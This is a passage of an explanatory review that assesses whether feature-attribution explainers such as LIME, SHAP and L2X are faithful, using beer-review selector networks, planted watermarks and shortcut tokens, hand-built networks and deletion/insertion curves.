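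So all three explainers detect a great deal about what the networks use, but random order is a weak baseline. Lei and colleagues had already found that their networks mostly select words about the right aspect. A rule that looked for opinion words near "foam" or "smell", without using the network, might therefore also do much better than chance. The published results don't include such a rule, so they don't show how much of the explainers' success comes from examining the network and how much a sensible guess about beer reviews would achieve.

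The explainers also differ in the size of their errors. Dividing the third measure by the second gives the average number of misplaced tokens per review that contains an error. This average is 25 to 40 for LIME, depending on the network, 12 to 14 for L2X, and 6 or 7 for SHAP on the first two networks. LIME errs less often than L2X on the appearance network, but when it does err, it tends to rank a decisive word far down the list. A user who reads only the top five words would miss that word however far down it is, so the second measure matters more to this user than the third.

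### How the explainers were set up

Camburu used the explainers' code as published by their developers, mostly with its default settings for text. L2X trained for up to 30 passes through the data instead of the usual five, and its word vectors had 200 entries to match those of the beer networks.

L2X also needs K, the number of tokens to select. To test it under realistic conditions, in which a user doesn't know how many tokens the network relies on, Camburu set K to the average number of tokens that people had highlighted in a hand-labeled part of the collection. This was 23 for appearance, 18 for aroma and 13 for palate. The networks selected fewer tokens on average.

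Camburu says in her thesis that she raised the number of masked versions to 10,000 per review for LIME and SHAP because the reviews were long. The 2019 paper describes the settings of both explainers as the defaults. Yet both publications print the same error rates to the second decimal. LIME and SHAP choose their masks at random, so a second run would almost certainly have given slightly different figures. The two tables must therefore come from the same run, and one of the two descriptions is inaccurate. The thesis is probably right because it is more specific. The difference matters because too few masks could easily explain some of the errors.

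Camburu ran each explainer only once, for lack of time, but points out that the number of reviews is large. This is a good answer for LIME and SHAP because they draw new masks for every review, so random variation largely averages out over thousands of reviews. It is a weaker answer for L2X, which learns one selector per network and applies it to all the reviews. If training happened to produce a poor selector for palate, it would affect the explanations of all 16,494 palate reviews. The target models have the same limitation, since there is only one trained network per aspect.

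### An average that cannot be right

One of the table's figures for SHAP on the palate reviews must be wrong. The table lists an average of 9.25 misplaced tokens per review, with a standard deviation of 9.70, but also lists only 9.20% of reviews as having any misplaced token.

If a share $p$ of the reviews contains an error and the average over all reviews is $\mu$, the reviews with an error must have $\mu/p$ misplaced tokens on average. Here that is about 100. The standard deviation is smallest when each of those reviews has exactly that number, in which case it equals

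$$\mu\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}=9.25\times\sqrt{\frac{0.908}{0.092}}\approx 29$$

The printed 9.70 is a third of this minimum. The other eight averages in the table are compatible with their standard deviations. A hundred misplaced tokens would also be odd, since a random order would misplace only about 70 in a typical palate review.

A misplaced decimal point would explain the figure. An average of 0.925 would mean about ten misplaced tokens in each review with an error, not far from SHAP's results on the other two networks. This is an inference, and a wrong first digit is also possible, because all the other averages in the table have two decimals. But one can say something without knowing which mistake it was. If the standard deviation and the 9.20% are correct, the average can't be higher than about 3.1. (If the two other numbers in the row were correct instead, at least 48% of the reviews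 would have to contain an error.)

The published table marks LIME's 3.48 as the best average for palate, but an average of at most 3.1 would put SHAP ahead on all three networks. Camburu and colleagues also say that SHAP places only about one unselected token too high for appearance and aroma but around nine for palate, a contrast that comes entirely from the faulty figure.

### The "gorgeous" review

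One of the palate reviews describes a black 2009 beer that smells and tastes of roasted malt and slightly of coffee and bitter chocolate. The reviewer praises its "great mouthfeel and gorgeous lacing" (the foam that clings to the glass) and calls it a solid beer, but had expected more. The network selected only the token "gorgeous", and removing it changes the score by at least 0.1. Under the test's rules, an explainer must therefore rank "gorgeous" first.

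The word is unexpected for a network that scores palate, because the reviewer uses it to describe the foam. Most people would have guessed "great mouthfeel".

According to the 2019 paper, LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" in the first two places. L2X ranked "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest. "Gorgeous" was not among its top 13 tokens, so this review alone would add at least 13 misplaced tokens to L2X's total. Camburu and colleagues remark that human judges who assumed the network behaves reasonably would probably have accepted L2X's ranking.

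Camburu's thesis presents the same review with a different L2X output, whose top tokens include "mouthfeel", "lacing", "and" and a comma. LIME gives "gorgeous" a weight of almost zero. Camburu draws the opposite lesson about human judges here, saying that this explanation would make people trust the network less, although the network had relied on an informative word. Both remarks are reasonable for the output they describe. People would have approved of the earlier unfaithful explanation because it looked sensible, and they would have blamed the network for the explainer's mistake in this one.

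The change in L2X's output is hard to reconcile with the unchanged error rates. If Camburu ran each explainer only once for the table, at least one of the two versions of the example must come from another run or from different settings. This suggests that L2X's explanation of a given review can change considerably when L2X is retrained.

The example is also not clear-cut, because an unselected word may have influenced the selector, as in any review in the test. If removing "mouthfeel" changed the score, LIME and SHAP would have had some reason to rank it highly.

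Camburu and colleagues also print a review from the aroma test, about a dark amber-red beer with a "thick" smell. LIME's five most important tokens are "and", "maltiness", a comma, "flavour" and "malt". SHAP's are two occurrences of "aroma", "rich", "some" and a comma, and L2X's are "aroma", "rich", "little", "which" and a period. LIME's list shares only a comma with SHAP's and nothing with L2X's, although all three describe the same prediction by the same network. The test can't show which list is best if all their tokens belong to the selection. The commas may not be errors either, since the network may have selected them as part of a phrase.

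### Why SHAP did well on L2X's kind of test

The beer-review test's pointwise standard is closer to L2X's goal than to SHAP's. Camburu and colleagues note with some surprise that LIME and SHAP still did better than L2X on most measures.

SHAP has a lower error than L2X in eight of the nine comparisons, and the exception is the impossible average for palate. LIME has a lower error than L2X in only five. On the aroma network, L2X beats LIME on all three measures, though on the second by less than half a percentage point. The main result to explain is therefore SHAP's lead over L2X.

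The first of Camburu's two hypotheses is that the two kinds of correct explanation may hardly differ on these reviews. A good SHAP ranking would pass the test as easily as a good sufficient subset if the networks select most redundant words along with the deciding ones, or if the reviews contain few redundant words.

The way the reviews were chosen supports this hypothesis. Every remaining review has at least one clearly relevant token, and such a token will often have a high Shapley value too. But the hypothesis explains only why the test isn't unfair to SHAP, not why L2X does worse.

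The second hypothesis is that L2X does worse because K is fixed, while the number of tokens the networks use varies from review to review. For appearance, the standard deviation of the selection's size is 8.4 tokens, half the average, so no single K could suit all the reviews. The values of K that Camburu took from the human highlights were also too high on average, by 36% for appearance, 42% for palate and 61% for aroma. L2X's errors on the first measure increase in the same order, from 6.58% to 12.77% and 12.95%. That fits the hypothesis, but there are only three networks, and they differ in other ways too. Retraining L2X with K set to the average sizes of the networks' selections (17, 11 and 9) would test the hypothesis directly, but neither publication reports doing this.

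Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, suggest giving users both kinds of explanation, because together they can show that a word is redundant for one prediction but still informative for the model in general. If a beer review contained such a word and the network hadn't selected it, SHAP could be penalized for showing that the word is informative in general.

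### What passing would mean

An explainer passes only if all its errors are zero, and none of the three comes close. Even a perfect result would be limited evidence of faithfulness, because the test checks only how the explainer ranks the tokens and ignores their weights. The weights from LIME and SHAP also indicate whether a token raised or lowered the score and by how much, and an explainer could get the sign of every weight wrong without making an error on this test.

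The test is still harder to pass than some others. Camburu compares it with a check by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), which requires only that an explainer give different explanations for a network trained on real data and one that is untrained or trained on randomized data. An explainer could pass that check and still rank the wrong word first.

Requiring zero errors is also strict because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, faithfulness is a matter of degree and a few counterexamples shouldn't be enough to call a method unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which deals with natural-language explanations for tasks that combine images and text, cites this argument and adopts Camburu's definition of faithfulness. On Jacovi and Goldberg's view, the error rates are more useful than the verdict that all three explainers failed. Someone who needs a rough idea of which words matter may be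 content with a method whose top word is wrong in 4% of cases. The same rate is harder to accept for a decision about a single patient or defendant, because the explanation doesn't show whether it is one of the wrong ones.

Camburu published the three sets of reviews so that researchers could test other explainers on them without repeating the checks. The sets don't seem to have become a standard benchmark. One online catalogue lists 40 citations for the 2019 paper, but no independent replication of the error rates appears to have been published. Camburu and colleagues returned to small rule-based models in their 2020 follow-up, which contains no new results on networks.

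Camburu and colleagues also described how to transfer the test to images. A network would first select some super-pixels and then classify the image with the rest blurred, and the same checks would show which images to keep. They expected the results on beer reviews to represent the explainers' fundamental limits, because LIME, SHAP and L2X are general methods whose developers had demonstrated them on both text and images. The results in the table vary too much to assume this. LIME's rate on the first measure is five times as high for aroma as for palate, although the networks have the same architecture and both score beer reviews.

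## Training or building networks to use known features

The beer-review test requires an unusual network that selects its own inputs. Researchers can also obtain ground truth from ordinary networks if they control the training data. They add a feature, such as a watermark on a photo, and arrange the labels so that a network can't be accurate without using it. If the trained network is accurate, it must use that feature, and they can check whether an explainer finds it.

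### Forcing a network to use a watermark

Adding a feature that predicts the label doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a collection of X-ray images, some of which come from a cancer center that stamps the time in the corner. These images show cancer more often than the rest, so a network could learn to detect cancer from the timestamp. But it could also use the tissue and ignore the timestamp. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in a 2020 test by Adebayo and colleagues, in which the background of each photo revealed whether the animal was a dog or a bird. The test treated only the background as the correct explanation, but a network trained on these photos was highly accurate with either the background or the animal alone.

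Zhou and colleagues therefore begin by making the original content less useful. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A network that sees only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, each new label is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the image's original content. The next step is to change each image according to its new label, for instance by putting a watermark on every image that is now labeled positive. The watermark predicts the new labels perfectly, so a network whose accuracy exceeds $p^*$ must be using it.

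A network could also exceed $p^*$ by luck on a small test set. The probability that a network without access to the watermark gets at least $k$ of $N$ test images right is at most

$$\sum_{n=k}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

For 190 correct answers out of 200 with coin-toss labels, this is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

The network may also use the absence of a feature. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network can classify an image as negative because the top has no watermark. An explainer that highlights the top edge would then be right. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept as correct every part of the image that any of the planted changes could have affected.

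### Bird photos with artifacts

For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photos of each of several bird species and trained networks to distinguish pairs that are easy to confuse, such as two kinds of tern. They labeled each image positive or negative at random, with equal probability, and altered only the positive images. They used one of five artifacts: a blurred border, a darkened center, a stripe with shifted colors, a stripe with random pixels, or a watermark with "IMG" and four digits.

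They tested LIME, SHAP and three gradient-based explainers, which calculate how the output responds to tiny changes in the input or in the network's inner layers. For SHAP they used GradientSHAP, a variant that relies on the network's gradients, so the results don't carry over directly to KernelSHAP. If $s_i$ is the weight that an explainer gives to pixel $i$, $R$ the region that the artifact can affect, and $D$ the number of pixels, the score is

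$$\text{share}(R)=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, and 70% of them reached an accuracy of more than 95%. For these networks, close to 100% of an explainer's weight should fall inside the region known to matter, but none of the five explainers achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. For regions that covered 40% of the image, it placed an average of 69% of its weight inside the region, roughly halfway between the score of about 40% expected from random weights and a perfect score.

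The results also depended strongly on the artifact. Explainers often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. For LIME, this is because masking can hide a watermark but can't add one to an image that has none. If no mask changes the output much, all of LIME's weights are close to zero, and random variation determines how they are distributed. The score measures only each region's share of the total weight, so it can't distinguish this case from one where LIME gives large weights to the wrong regions. A user who looks at the highlighted regions without checking the size of the weights couldn't distinguish them either.

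As a network becomes more accurate during training, it must rely more on the artifact, so the share should rise. It rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP also found larger watermarks more easily than small ones, although people need explainers most for artifacts they would otherwise overlook.

Another 120 networks had labels that still depended partly on the bird, with $r$ between 0.5 and 1. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to work out how much credit the artifact should get for the accuracy. Without any information, the accuracy is 0.5. With the artifact alone it is 1, and with both the artifact and the bird it is also 1. With the bird alone it is some number $a$, which can't exceed $r$. The artifact's Shapley value is

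$$\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-a)=0.75-\tfrac{a}{2}$$

The total to divide is 0.5, so the artifact's share is $1.5-a$, or at least $1.5-r$. For $r = 0.8$, an explainer should give the artifact at least 70%. The share SHAP gave watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but the shares it gave the other artifacts showed no such trend. Zhou and colleagues find this concerning for a method that approximates Shapley values. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because their calculation divides the accuracy on many images, whereas SHAP divides the output for a single image.

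### Articles in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues also assigned random labels to 12,000 reviews from BeerAdvocate, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Networks trained on these reviews reached more than 97% accuracy. The researchers examined attention in these networks rather than running LIME or SHAP. Attention is the set of weights some networks use to average their word vectors, and people sometimes read it as an explanation. In one network, the articles got 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words, even though they were the only words useful for predicting the label.

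Selector-predictor networks did much better. Except for one faulty network, they selected almost all the articles and little else. In a harder version of the task, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label, while those in the other half were all "a" or all "the" at random. The networks trained with Lei and colleagues' sampling method, the kind Camburu and colleagues used, now selected some of the useless articles and missed some of the useful ones. This supports Camburu and colleagues' decision not to treat every selected token as relevant.

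### Planted tokens in LSTM and BERT models

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested LIME on text in a way closer to how developers would use it. They wanted to know which explainer would help a developer discover a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on the training data but probably not elsewhere. Networks do learn such rules. For example, they cite findings that BERT models trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "7 / 10".

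They planted three kinds of shortcut, made of invented tokens that don't occur in the original texts:

- With a single token, #0 means that the text belongs to class 0, and #1 means that it belongs to class 1.
- With a token in context, #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a third token is also present.
- With an ordered pair, both #0 and #1 are present, and the one that comes first gives the class.

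Bastings and colleagues copied texts from the original data, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the label according to the shortcut. These texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the two shortcuts that need more than one token, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the network would learn that one token alone doesn't determine the label.

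They trained two kinds of network on the mixed data. An LSTM reads the words in sequence, much like the beer-scoring network. BERT is a transformer, like today's large language models, but far smaller, with about 109 million parameters. To check that each network had learned the shortcut, they tested it on new texts that all contained one. Every network got at least 99.7% right. Networks trained on the original data alone got 50%, so nothing else in these texts predicted the label. Training with the shortcuts lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the networks had also learned the real task.

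The explainer then ranked the tokens by how much they supported the prediction. Precision is the proportion of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting only the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the other shortcuts. The table compares LIME, with 3,000 masks per text, to two simple gradient methods. "Gradient" is the length of a token's gradient vector, which ignores whether the token supports or opposes the prediction. "Gradient × input" multiplies the gradient by the token's vector and keeps the sign. SST2 contains short film reviews of about 20 tokens, IMDB contains film reviews about ten times as long, and Toxicity contains comments from Wikipedia.

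| Data | Shortcut | LSTM: LIME | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: gradient × input | BERT: LIME | BERT: gradient | BERT: gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | single token | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| SST2 | token in context | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SST2 | ordered pair | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| IMDB | single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
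| IMDB | token in context | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| IMDB | ordered pair | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity | single token | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Toxicity | token in context | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Toxicity | ordered pair | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

LIME almost always found a single planted token, but its precision averaged about 0.76 for the other two shortcuts. A test with only single tokens would therefore have made LIME look nearly perfect, as tests on linear models did. The best explainer also depended on the network. The plain gradient was excellent on BERT but found only about half of the tokens in the LSTM's two-token shortcuts, while gradient × input was much better on the LSTM than on BERT.

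LIME's precision also depended on its settings. For a single token in BERT's toxicity data, it was 0.67 with 100 masks and 0.98 with 1,000, and using 3,000 brought little further improvement. On SST2 with a token in context, LIME's precision on BERT was 0.88 when it replaced masked words with BERT's token for unknown words and 0.62 when it used BERT's special mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is because BERT's training on the reviews included the unknown-word token but not the mask token. All the figures come from one trained network per combination.

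### A missing token that may not be an error

Bastings and colleagues also report how far down the ranking one has to go to find all the planted tokens. For BERT on IMDB with a token in context, the average is 97 places for LIME and 2 for the gradient.

The 97 is surprisingly high for a precision of 0.77. If LIME always has one of the two tokens in its top two, it misses the other in 46% of the reviews, and in those reviews the missing token must rank about 208th on average. The reviews have roughly 200 tokens, so the missing token is usually near the bottom, where LIME puts tokens that oppose the prediction.

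That ranking could be faithful. Suppose the network has learned to predict class 1 whenever the context token appears without #0. It would still classify every text with a complete shortcut correctly. But in a text of class 0, the context token would push the output toward class 1, and only #0 would push it back. An explainer that measures average influence should rank the context token last, and the test would count this as an error. The ordinary texts with a lone context token make the network less likely to learn this rule, but the accuracy checks don't rule it out.

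The plain gradient has an advantage here because it ignores the sign, ranking a strongly opposing token as high as a strongly supporting one. It can therefore score perfectly even if the network has learned this lopsided rule. Part of its lead over LIME on BERT may come from how the test is scored. Checking the network's output on texts with only the context token would show whether this is the case.

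### Pasted objects and hospital tags

Two research groups at Google and MIT planted features in images to test explainers, most of them gradient-based. They didn't test LIME or SHAP, but they verified in different ways which features their networks used.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They made 1,000 images of each combination and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. They then removed the objects or replaced the scenes with gray:

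| Images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| object on gray | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, an accuracy of about 10% is no better than guessing. Yang and Kim assume only that an object matters less to the scene network than to the object network, not that the scene network ignores objects entirely. An explainer should therefore give the object less weight when explaining the scene network. This comparison doesn't require knowing how important the object is to either network.

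Yang and Kim also varied the dog's importance in smaller steps. When they pasted a dog into every bamboo forest and no other scene, removing it lowered the scene network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every scene had a dog, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Most of the explainers hardly responded to such differences. In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted a picture of a dog until adding it to an image barely changed the network's output. Most of the explainers still gave it much more weight than the original pixels in over 80% of the images.

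Zhou and colleagues object that the networks never saw gray backgrounds in training, so the scene network could fail on them because they look strange rather than because it depends on the scene. They add that cutting out an object can leave its outline visible, as when a dog-shaped hole reveals that the scene contained a dog.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, checked whether networks relied on a planted feature by adding it to images instead of removing something from them. The features were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and the images were X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs. Each feature belonged to one class. They took images without the feature that the network assigned to other classes, added the feature, and counted how many the network then assigned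 to the feature's class. If it reassigned more than 85%, they considered the network reliant on the feature. If it reassigned fewer than 10% for every feature and class, they considered the network normal.

Adebayo and colleagues had both networks that used a planted feature and normal networks that didn't, so they could look for false alarms as well as misses. The gradient-based explainers could reveal a tag or stripes to someone who already suspected them and examined the right class. They were less effective for blurred backgrounds, and they sometimes highlighted a planted feature in explanations of normal networks.

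Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network for use. Among those who hadn't heard about possible planted features, none of the explanations helped expose a network that relied on one. Among those who had, only an explainer that measures a network's sensitivity to user-chosen concepts was effective, and only for visible features.

One part of this test compares explanations of untagged images from a network that relies on the tag with those from a normal network, to see whether an engineer who doesn't know about the tag would notice a difference. An explainer can fail this comparison and still be faithful, because a correct explanation of a prediction on an untagged image doesn't have to show that the network would react to a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explainers may detect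 unknown features of this kind.

### What high accuracy doesn't prove

In all these experiments, the planted feature is known to matter, but it is harder to show that nothing else does. For example, a network might add up evidence for the positive class, with a watermark contributing 4 and its absence −4, and one species of tern contributing 1 and the other −1. The sign of the sum always matches the watermark, so the network classifies every image correctly. But when the watermark is present, the species still changes the probability of the positive class from 95.3% to 99.3%. Switching the watermark changes the sum by 8 and switching the species changes it by 2, so a faithful explainer might well give the watermark 80% of the weight, whereas Zhou and colleagues would expect almost 100%.

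They acknowledge that their networks may be slightly "distracted" by other features, but argue that this can explain only the few remaining errors. The low error rate limits how often other features change the predicted class, but not how much they change the probability, which is what LIME and SHAP explain. The effect is probably small, because the species doesn't help predict labels that are coin tosses, but we can't tell how small from the accuracy.

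Bastings and colleagues' test is less vulnerable to this problem because it requires only that the planted tokens rank first. Their networks also use ordinary words, since they classify ordinary texts well. To check that the planted tokens influence the networks more than ordinary words do, Bastings and colleagues also made texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label. The results were very similar.

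Another solution is to build the network so that certain features can't influence the output. An explainer that gives weight to any of these features is wrong, however accurate the network is. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) proposes a test of this kind, DiFull, which distinguishes possible from impossible attributions.

### A network with hand-set weights

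In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set every weight of the network themselves instead of training it. To show why carefully designed data may not be enough, they also trained a network on two images, each with one object in the center and another near the edge, intending it to use both objects. The network classified both images correctly. It was still 100% accurate with only the objects near the edge, but no better than chance with only those in the center.

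Their main hand-built network identifies which color covers the most pixels. It uses the function ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. To check whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$, the network computes

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

This is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. To check whether $x$ equals $N$, it combines two such comparisons:

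$$I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\bigr)$$

For $N = 127$, the input 127 is greater than 126 but not greater than 127, so the result is 1 − 0 = 1. The input 130 is greater than both, which gives 1 − 1 = 0, and the input 100 is greater than neither, which gives 0 − 0 = 0.

A pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Orange, for example, is (255, 127, 0). The network detects an orange pixel with

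$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_{255}(r)+I_{127}(g)+I_0(b)-2\bigr)$$

This is 3 − 2 = 1 if all three values match, and 0 otherwise. Further layers add up the ones for each color, and the softmax function then converts the counts into probabilities, making each color's probability proportional to $e$ raised to its count.

Suppose an image has three orange pixels and two blue ones on a dark gray background. The probability of orange is $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or 0.73. Removing one orange pixel lowers it to 0.5, and removing one blue pixel raises it to 0.88. Changing a background pixel to any other value that the network doesn't count has no effect. The correct explanation of "orange" therefore gives all orange pixels the same positive weight, all blue pixels the same negative weight, and all background pixels zero weight.

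Trained networks often behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. Zhang and colleagues imitate this by adding channels that respond to any color other than the background and the colors to be counted. These channels have random connections to the next layers, so replacing a pixel with black can change the output arbitrarily.

### How LIME and SHAP did on the hand-built networks

Zhang and colleagues score an explanation by its precision (how much of its weight falls on relevant pixels) and its recall (how much of the relevant area it covers), and combine them into an F1 score between 0 and 1. An explainer passes if it scores at least 0.5.

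DeepSHAP, the variant of SHAP for neural networks, passed the test when the signs of its weights were ignored. It failed when positive and negative weights were scored separately, because it often gave negative weights to pixels that supported the prediction and positive weights to pixels that counted against it. The baseline may have contributed, because DeepSHAP compared each image with a black one, although the background was dark gray and the network reacted randomly to black. In a second hand-built network, where the background was black, DeepSHAP's precision and recall were close to perfect for nearly all images.

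LIME's result depended on the algorithm that divided the image into super-pixels. It failed with Felzenszwalb, a standard algorithm. It passed with Quickshift at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6, and passed at both thresholds with SAM, a newer neural network that divides images into objects. LIME with Quickshift ranked first among the eight explainers Zhang and colleagues compared on the color-counting task, whether or not the network reacted randomly to unfamiliar colors.

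The thresholds are less modest than they seem for LIME. About half the pixels within each colored patch have the background color, because Zhang and colleagues chose them at random. An algorithm that outlined every patch perfectly would include these irrelevant pixels, and LIME gives all the pixels in a super-pixel the same weight. The precision would then be about 0.5. Even with perfect recall, the F1 score would be

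$$\frac{2\times0.5\times1}{0.5+1}\approx0.67$$

LIME could exceed this only if its super-pixels were small enough to separate individual pixels within a patch. Some of its apparent error therefore comes from the coarseness of its super-pixels, and it could still have identified the right patches.

### Is a hand-built network a fair test?

The obvious objection to this approach is that people don't need explanations of networks that do artificial tasks such as counting orange pixels. Zhang and colleagues concede that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones, although one has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as a small standard image network. Bastings and colleagues make the same objection to the LSTMs that Hao built by hand for text in 2020. They say that such networks are certain to use particular features, but that the findings may not apply to real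 data. They add that networks like those in the beer-review test are not widely used.

Zhang and colleagues answer that explainers such as LIME are supposed to work on any model, so a failure on one network of a given kind disproves the claim that the explainer is faithful for all networks of that kind. This is logically correct, and it makes hand-built networks useful for disproving general claims. But a failure on a hand-built network doesn't show how often the explainer fails on trained networks, and a success is likewise weak evidence that it works on them.

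The color-counting network is also simpler than the related 17-layer network might suggest. Before the final softmax, each count is a sum of separate contributions from individual pixels, provided masking uses the background color. This makes the network similar to the linear models on which LIME and SHAP were likely to do well. After the softmax, however, the effect of changing a single pixel can be too small to detect. Every orange pixel contributes equally to the count, but if orange leads blue by 50 pixels, removing one orange pixel changes the probability by only about 3 × 10⁻²².

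Knowing every weight doesn't settle what the right explanation is, either. The second network counts white pixels and returns the remainder after dividing by 30. Zhang and colleagues treat every white pixel as equally relevant. An image with 100 white pixels gets the output 10, and because the pixels are interchangeable, each has a Shapley value of 0.1. An image with 120 white pixels gets the output 0, the same as a completely black image. Its Shapley values must be equal and add up to 0, so each is 0. An explainer that calculated them exactly would rate every pixel irrelevant, although the network counted all 120.

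Bastings and colleagues' results are another reason not to generalize from one hand-built network. An LSTM and BERT learned the same shortcut from the same data, but gradient × input found the single planted token every time in the LSTM and in only 29% to 59% of cases in BERT. If results differ this much between two trained networks, a network with hand-set weights is a poor guide to either. Zhang and colleagues expect that others could extend their construction to transformers by adding self-attention, which passes information between tokens, but the weights would still be unlike those that training produces.

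Zhou and colleagues suggest a more practical use for planted features. Before explaining the model they care about, developers should train similar models that are guaranteed to use certain known features, and check that their explainer finds those features. This gives them an error rate for their own data and type of network, but only for the kinds of feature they thought of planting. Bastings and colleagues' two-token shortcuts show how much a slightly more complicated feature can change the result.

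## Measuring importance by removing parts of the input

Planted features give ground truth only for networks that researchers train or build for the purpose. For other networks, a common check is to remove the features that the explainer ranked highest and measure how much the output changes. This requires no special training and no knowledge of how the network works. But LIME and SHAP also produce their explanations by masking parts of the input, so if a network reacts strangely to masked inputs, both the explanation and the test result can be misleading.

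### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores for explanations of images. For the deletion score, pixels are blackened step by step, starting with the most important, and the network's probability for the class it originally predicted is plotted against the fraction of pixels blackened. The score is the area under this curve. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area is better. For the insertion score, pixels are restored to a blurred copy of the image in the same order, so a larger area is better.

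Suppose a network gives a photo a probability of 0.9 for "dog", and an explainer ranks four patches in the order head, body, grass, sky. To keep the example simple, both scores use black as the replacement:

| Patches processed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability when removing them | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability when adding them | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

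Joining the points with straight lines gives the areas

$$\text{deletion}=\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{0.9}{2}+0.5+0.2+0.1+\tfrac{0.1}{2}\right)=0.325$$

$$\text{insertion}=\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{0.1}{2}+0.6+0.8+0.9+\tfrac{0.9}{2}\right)=0.7$$

The opposite ranking, which starts with the sky, produces the same images in reverse order. It scores 0.7 on deletion and 0.325 on insertion, so it does worse on both.

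Petsiuk and colleagues used the scores to test their own explainer, also named RISE. It masks an image at random many times and rates each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible. On ResNet50, a standard image network, LIME had a deletion score of 0.122 and an insertion score of 0.694, compared with 0.108 and 0.727 for RISE. LIME also came second to RISE on both scores for another network, VGG16. However, LIME used only 1,000 masks per image, while RISE used 8,000 for ResNet50 and 4,000 for VGG16.

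The two scores can favor different explainers. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), LIME beat DeepLIFT on ImageNet photos by insertion (0.34 to 0.28) but lost by deletion (0.051 to 0.014, where lower is better). *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that deletion starts from the original image and so tests the network near it, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image far from it. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores. In its insertion results, an explainer that hides one patch at a time did worse than a random ranking in three of four cases. Such an explainer measures the effect of removing a patch from a nearly complete image, which may have little to do with the effect of adding one to a nearly blank image.

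### Bad rankings and damaged images

A poor score can mean that the ranking is wrong or that the network gives odd outputs on damaged images. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photo on a plain background, which a network may classify as a balloon. They use blur for insertion because it creates no sharp edges. They don't use it for deletion, because a good network can infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

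Odd reactions can also give a bad ranking a good score. Suppose that blackening the sky in the dog photo makes the network classify it as a night scene, and the probability of "dog" falls to 0.3. If it then falls to 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 as the other patches disappear, the ranking that starts with the sky has a deletion score of 0.29. This is lower, and so better, than the 0.325 of the ranking that starts with the head, even though the network used the head to recognize the dog in the original photo.

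### Retraining after removal

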